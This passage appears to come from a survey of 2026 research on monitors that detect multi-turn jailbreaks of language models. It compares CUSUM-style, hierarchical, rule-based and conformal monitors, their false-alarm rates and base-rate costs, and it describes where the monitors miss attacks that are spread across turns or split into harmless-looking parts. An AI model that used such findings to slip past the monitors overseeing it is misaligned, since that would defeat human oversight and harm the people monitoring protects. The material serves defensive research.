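Yan and colleagues cite CUSUM's optimality, but their version doesn't meet the conditions for it. The risk scores are a classifier's output, not likelihood ratios. And because the monitor subtracts the harmless average, the steps average zero in harmless conversations, whereas the theory requires a negative average. With such steps, a sum that resets at zero gradually wanders upwards. If the steps have a standard deviation of 1 nat and the threshold is 6.9, the first false alarm comes after about 65 turns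 on average instead of at least 1,000. This would hardly show in the main benchmark, where dialogues average about five turns, but it could matter in long conversations. The harmless dialogues were also synthetic, written by GPT-4o to match the attacks' topics.

*Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAST, a system trained to predict, from the text alone, how many turns remain before a failure. It predicted 88.3% of failures, on average 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. Its lead is longer than SafeDream's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the data sets differ and an attack that takes longer to succeed leaves more room for an early warning.

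### Judging whole conversations

The relationship between turns can also reveal an attack, and adding up separate scores for each turn misses this. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, used one network to summarise each message and a second, which also had access to the individual words, to compare the summaries. The system reads up to 24 messages of 256 tokens each and discards older ones.

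On 14,038 conversations, the trained detector caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a judge, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. The comparison favours the detector because its training data included other conversations from several of the same collections. Replacing the detector's second network with a plain average of the message summaries lowered the share of attacks caught to 75.6%, so the relations between messages carried useful evidence.

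This study doesn't test whether the detector recognises an attack before the model gives way. The detector reads the conversation up to the last user message and classifies it once. Hu and colleagues define an early-warning version but report no results for it. They count a conversation as an attack if any of the assistant's replies was harmful, so the detector may sometimes be recognising harm that has already occurred. The detector has no formal guarantee.

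*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how much evidence is spread across turns. Its monitor translates each exchange into 15 simple facts, such as whether the user has made a request to carry something out and whether the assistant has given substantive help. It then checks for ten forbidden patterns, four within a single exchange and six across neighbouring exchanges. It can hold back a reply while it checks.

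The monitor SpecGuard caught 90.7% to 98.4% of attacks on three benchmarks, with false alarm rates between 2.8% and 10.7%. On one benchmark of 1,680 attacks, the patterns that check a single exchange caught about 80%, so most of these attacks could be detected from one exchange, including the assistant's reply. Adding six patterns that span several turns caught another 184 attacks and raised only five more false alarms. Li and colleagues prove that SpecGuard applies its patterns correctly to the facts extracted from the text. The proof assumes nothing about attackers, but it doesn't cover extraction errors.

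### A guarantee about missed attacks

CUSUM's guarantee limits false alarms. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) instead limits how often a monitor halts an attack too late. The method works with any score that falls as a conversation becomes more suspicious, and it halts the conversation at the first turn where the score drops to a threshold. The developer chooses a target, such as halting 95% of attacks in time, and sets the threshold to meet it.

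1. Collect n attack conversations and label the last turn at which halting would still be acceptable.
2. For each possible threshold, count the conversations that it would halt in time.
3. Choose the least strict threshold that halts at least 0.95 × (n + 1) of them in time.

The threshold must let the monitor halt 95 of the 99 calibration conversations in time. The monitor then has at least a 95% chance of halting a new attack in time, averaged over possible calibration sets.

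The guarantee assumes that the new conversation and the calibration conversations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if all came from the same pool of attackers. It also assumes that the developer chose the score without using the calibration data. Turns within a conversation can depend on one another in any way, so Conf-Guard avoids one of CUSUM's main weaknesses. But new attack methods break exchangeability. When tests included strategies missing from the calibration set, the guarantee held in most but not all cases.

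The guarantee does not cover innocent users, so a monitor could satisfy it by immediately halting every conversation. Zhang and colleagues report that the guarantee holds even with 15 calibration conversations, but for a 95% target, the rule has to halt every conversation when it has fewer than 19 to calibrate on.

The monitor's usefulness therefore depends on its scores. With the threshold set to halt 5% of harmless conversations, between 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks written by other models succeeded. When people wrote the attacks and the harmless conversations came from real users, 19.8% of attacks succeeded, or 47.2% if the target model was instructed to comply. In these tests, the monitor could read each reply before the user did.

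### An audit of a CUSUM monitor

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found that a CUSUM monitor performed much worse. They ran 6,000 four-turn conversations on six open-weight models, using attacks that spread a harmful aim across the turns. The attack succeeded in 2,526 conversations, and the monitor raised an alarm in only 306 of them (12.1%). It also flagged 523 of the other 3,474 (15.1%), so an alarm was slightly less likely when the attack succeeded than when it failed.

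In terms of the theory, single turns carried almost no evidence on the monitor's scale. To reach a threshold of 6.9 in four turns, the total must rise by 1.7 nats per turn. If each message looks about as likely to come from an ordinary user as from an attacker, the total stays near zero and no threshold can separate the two. CUSUM's guarantee still holds in this case but is uninformative, because ln γ / D grows without limit as D approaches zero. Pratap and colleagues give the same explanation, though they infer it from the alarm rates.

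A conversation can contain more evidence than you would find by scoring each turn separately. In the earlier example with two linked symbols, the whole response carried 1.72 nats, but scoring each symbol separately and adding the results would find only 1.02. The rest comes from the match between the symbols. The audit adapted a monitor that was designed to judge the whole conversation so far and had a reported success rate of 93% on another benchmark. The audit itself added the CUSUM rule, which it applied to turn-level scores.

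The audit's 15.1% figure doesn't show how often this monitor would interrupt an ordinary user. All 6,000 conversations appear to have been attacks, so the "false alarms" were failed attacks, not innocent conversations. If an alarm ended the conversation, some of those attacks may have failed because the monitor stopped them.

A complete lack of evidence does not fully explain the results either. If alarms had been unrelated to success on each model, about 362 successful attacks would have triggered one. Only 306 did, nearly five standard errors fewer. One possible reason is that the most openly suspicious attacks are the easiest both to flag and to refuse, so the monitor mainly catches attacks that would have failed anyway. The data also combine two scoring methods, one based on keywords and one on a language model, which may have erred in different ways.

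### More context, and more realistic conversations

Giving a monitor more of the conversation can help, though it doesn't always. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector that flagged a conversation if any turn looked suspicious. The detector falsely flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations when it saw each user message alone, and 22.0% when it saw all the user's messages so far. It also missed fewer attacks when it saw the earlier messages.

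Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found the opposite with a detector that measures how training a model to comply with a prompt would change its parameters. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detector worked best on single messages, and adding history weakened the signal. Against successful attacks that escalated gradually, it did no better than chance with single messages, and with longer histories it ranked the attacks as less suspicious than ordinary conversations. On Qwen2.5 7B, it was close to chance overall and worked best with the full history.

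The choice of harmless conversations affected the results even more. The detector had a 98% chance of ranking a randomly chosen human-written attack above a randomly chosen synthetic harmless conversation, but only a 76% chance when the harmless conversation was real. A threshold chosen on the synthetic data flagged over 90% of the real harmless conversations. Real users change subject, get upset and ask about sensitive topics, so their messages differ less from an attacker's than synthetic ones do. This makes D smaller in the formula for the delay. These results are a reason to doubt the low false-alarm rates from benchmarks with synthetic harmless dialogues.

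Benchmarks can also overstate how well monitors time their alarms. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on AI agents. They credited a monitor only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful task. The best monitors separated harmful from harmless conversations well when the alarm could come at any point, but every monitor timed its alarms poorly on attacks that split a task into harmless-looking parts.

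### Base rates and the cost of halting

Attacks are common in benchmarks but rare in ordinary use. In the test by Hu and colleagues, 41.7% of conversations were attacks, and 95.9% of the detector's alarms were correct. The table shows how the share of correct alarms would change if attacks were rarer and the error rates stayed the same.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Genuine alarms if 1 in 100 is an attack | If 1 in 1,000 is an attack |
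|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 25% | 3.2% |
| SpecGuard, Chinese dialogues | 98.4% | 2.8% | 26% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, English dialogues | 96.9% | 10.7% | 8% | 0.9% |
| SafeDream, main benchmark | 88.7% | 7.9% | 10% | 1.1% |
| RECAST | 88.3% | 12.3% | 7% | 0.7% |

The hierarchical detector catches 92.1% of attacks and flags 2.8% of innocent conversations, so an alarm raises the odds of an attack about 33-fold. Most alarms would still be false if only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack. In a million conversations, the detector would catch 921 of the 1,000 attacks and flag about 28,000 innocent conversations, or 30 for every attack caught. Halting at every alarm would make sense only if stopping one attack were worth interrupting 30 innocent conversations. That may be true when the attack seeks help with a biological weapon, but not when it seeks a rude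 joke. For even half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

At a false-positive rate of 2.8% per conversation, a user who has 100 harmless conversations has a 94% chance of being interrupted at least once if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, since people who often discuss medicine, security or violence for legitimate reasons are likely to be interrupted more often than others.

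Pramod and colleagues therefore compare monitors by the share of attacks they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate, since a developer can stop or review only a small fraction of harmless conversations. An alarm can also trigger a second check instead of an immediate halt. If the second check were as accurate as the hierarchical detector and made independent errors, about 52% of the conversations flagged by both would be attacks, even if only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack. Requiring both checks to flag a conversation would catch 85% of attacks, compared with 92% for one check. In practice, the two checks will often flag the same harmless conversations, and the model has more time to give way while the second check runs, unless the system holds back the reply.
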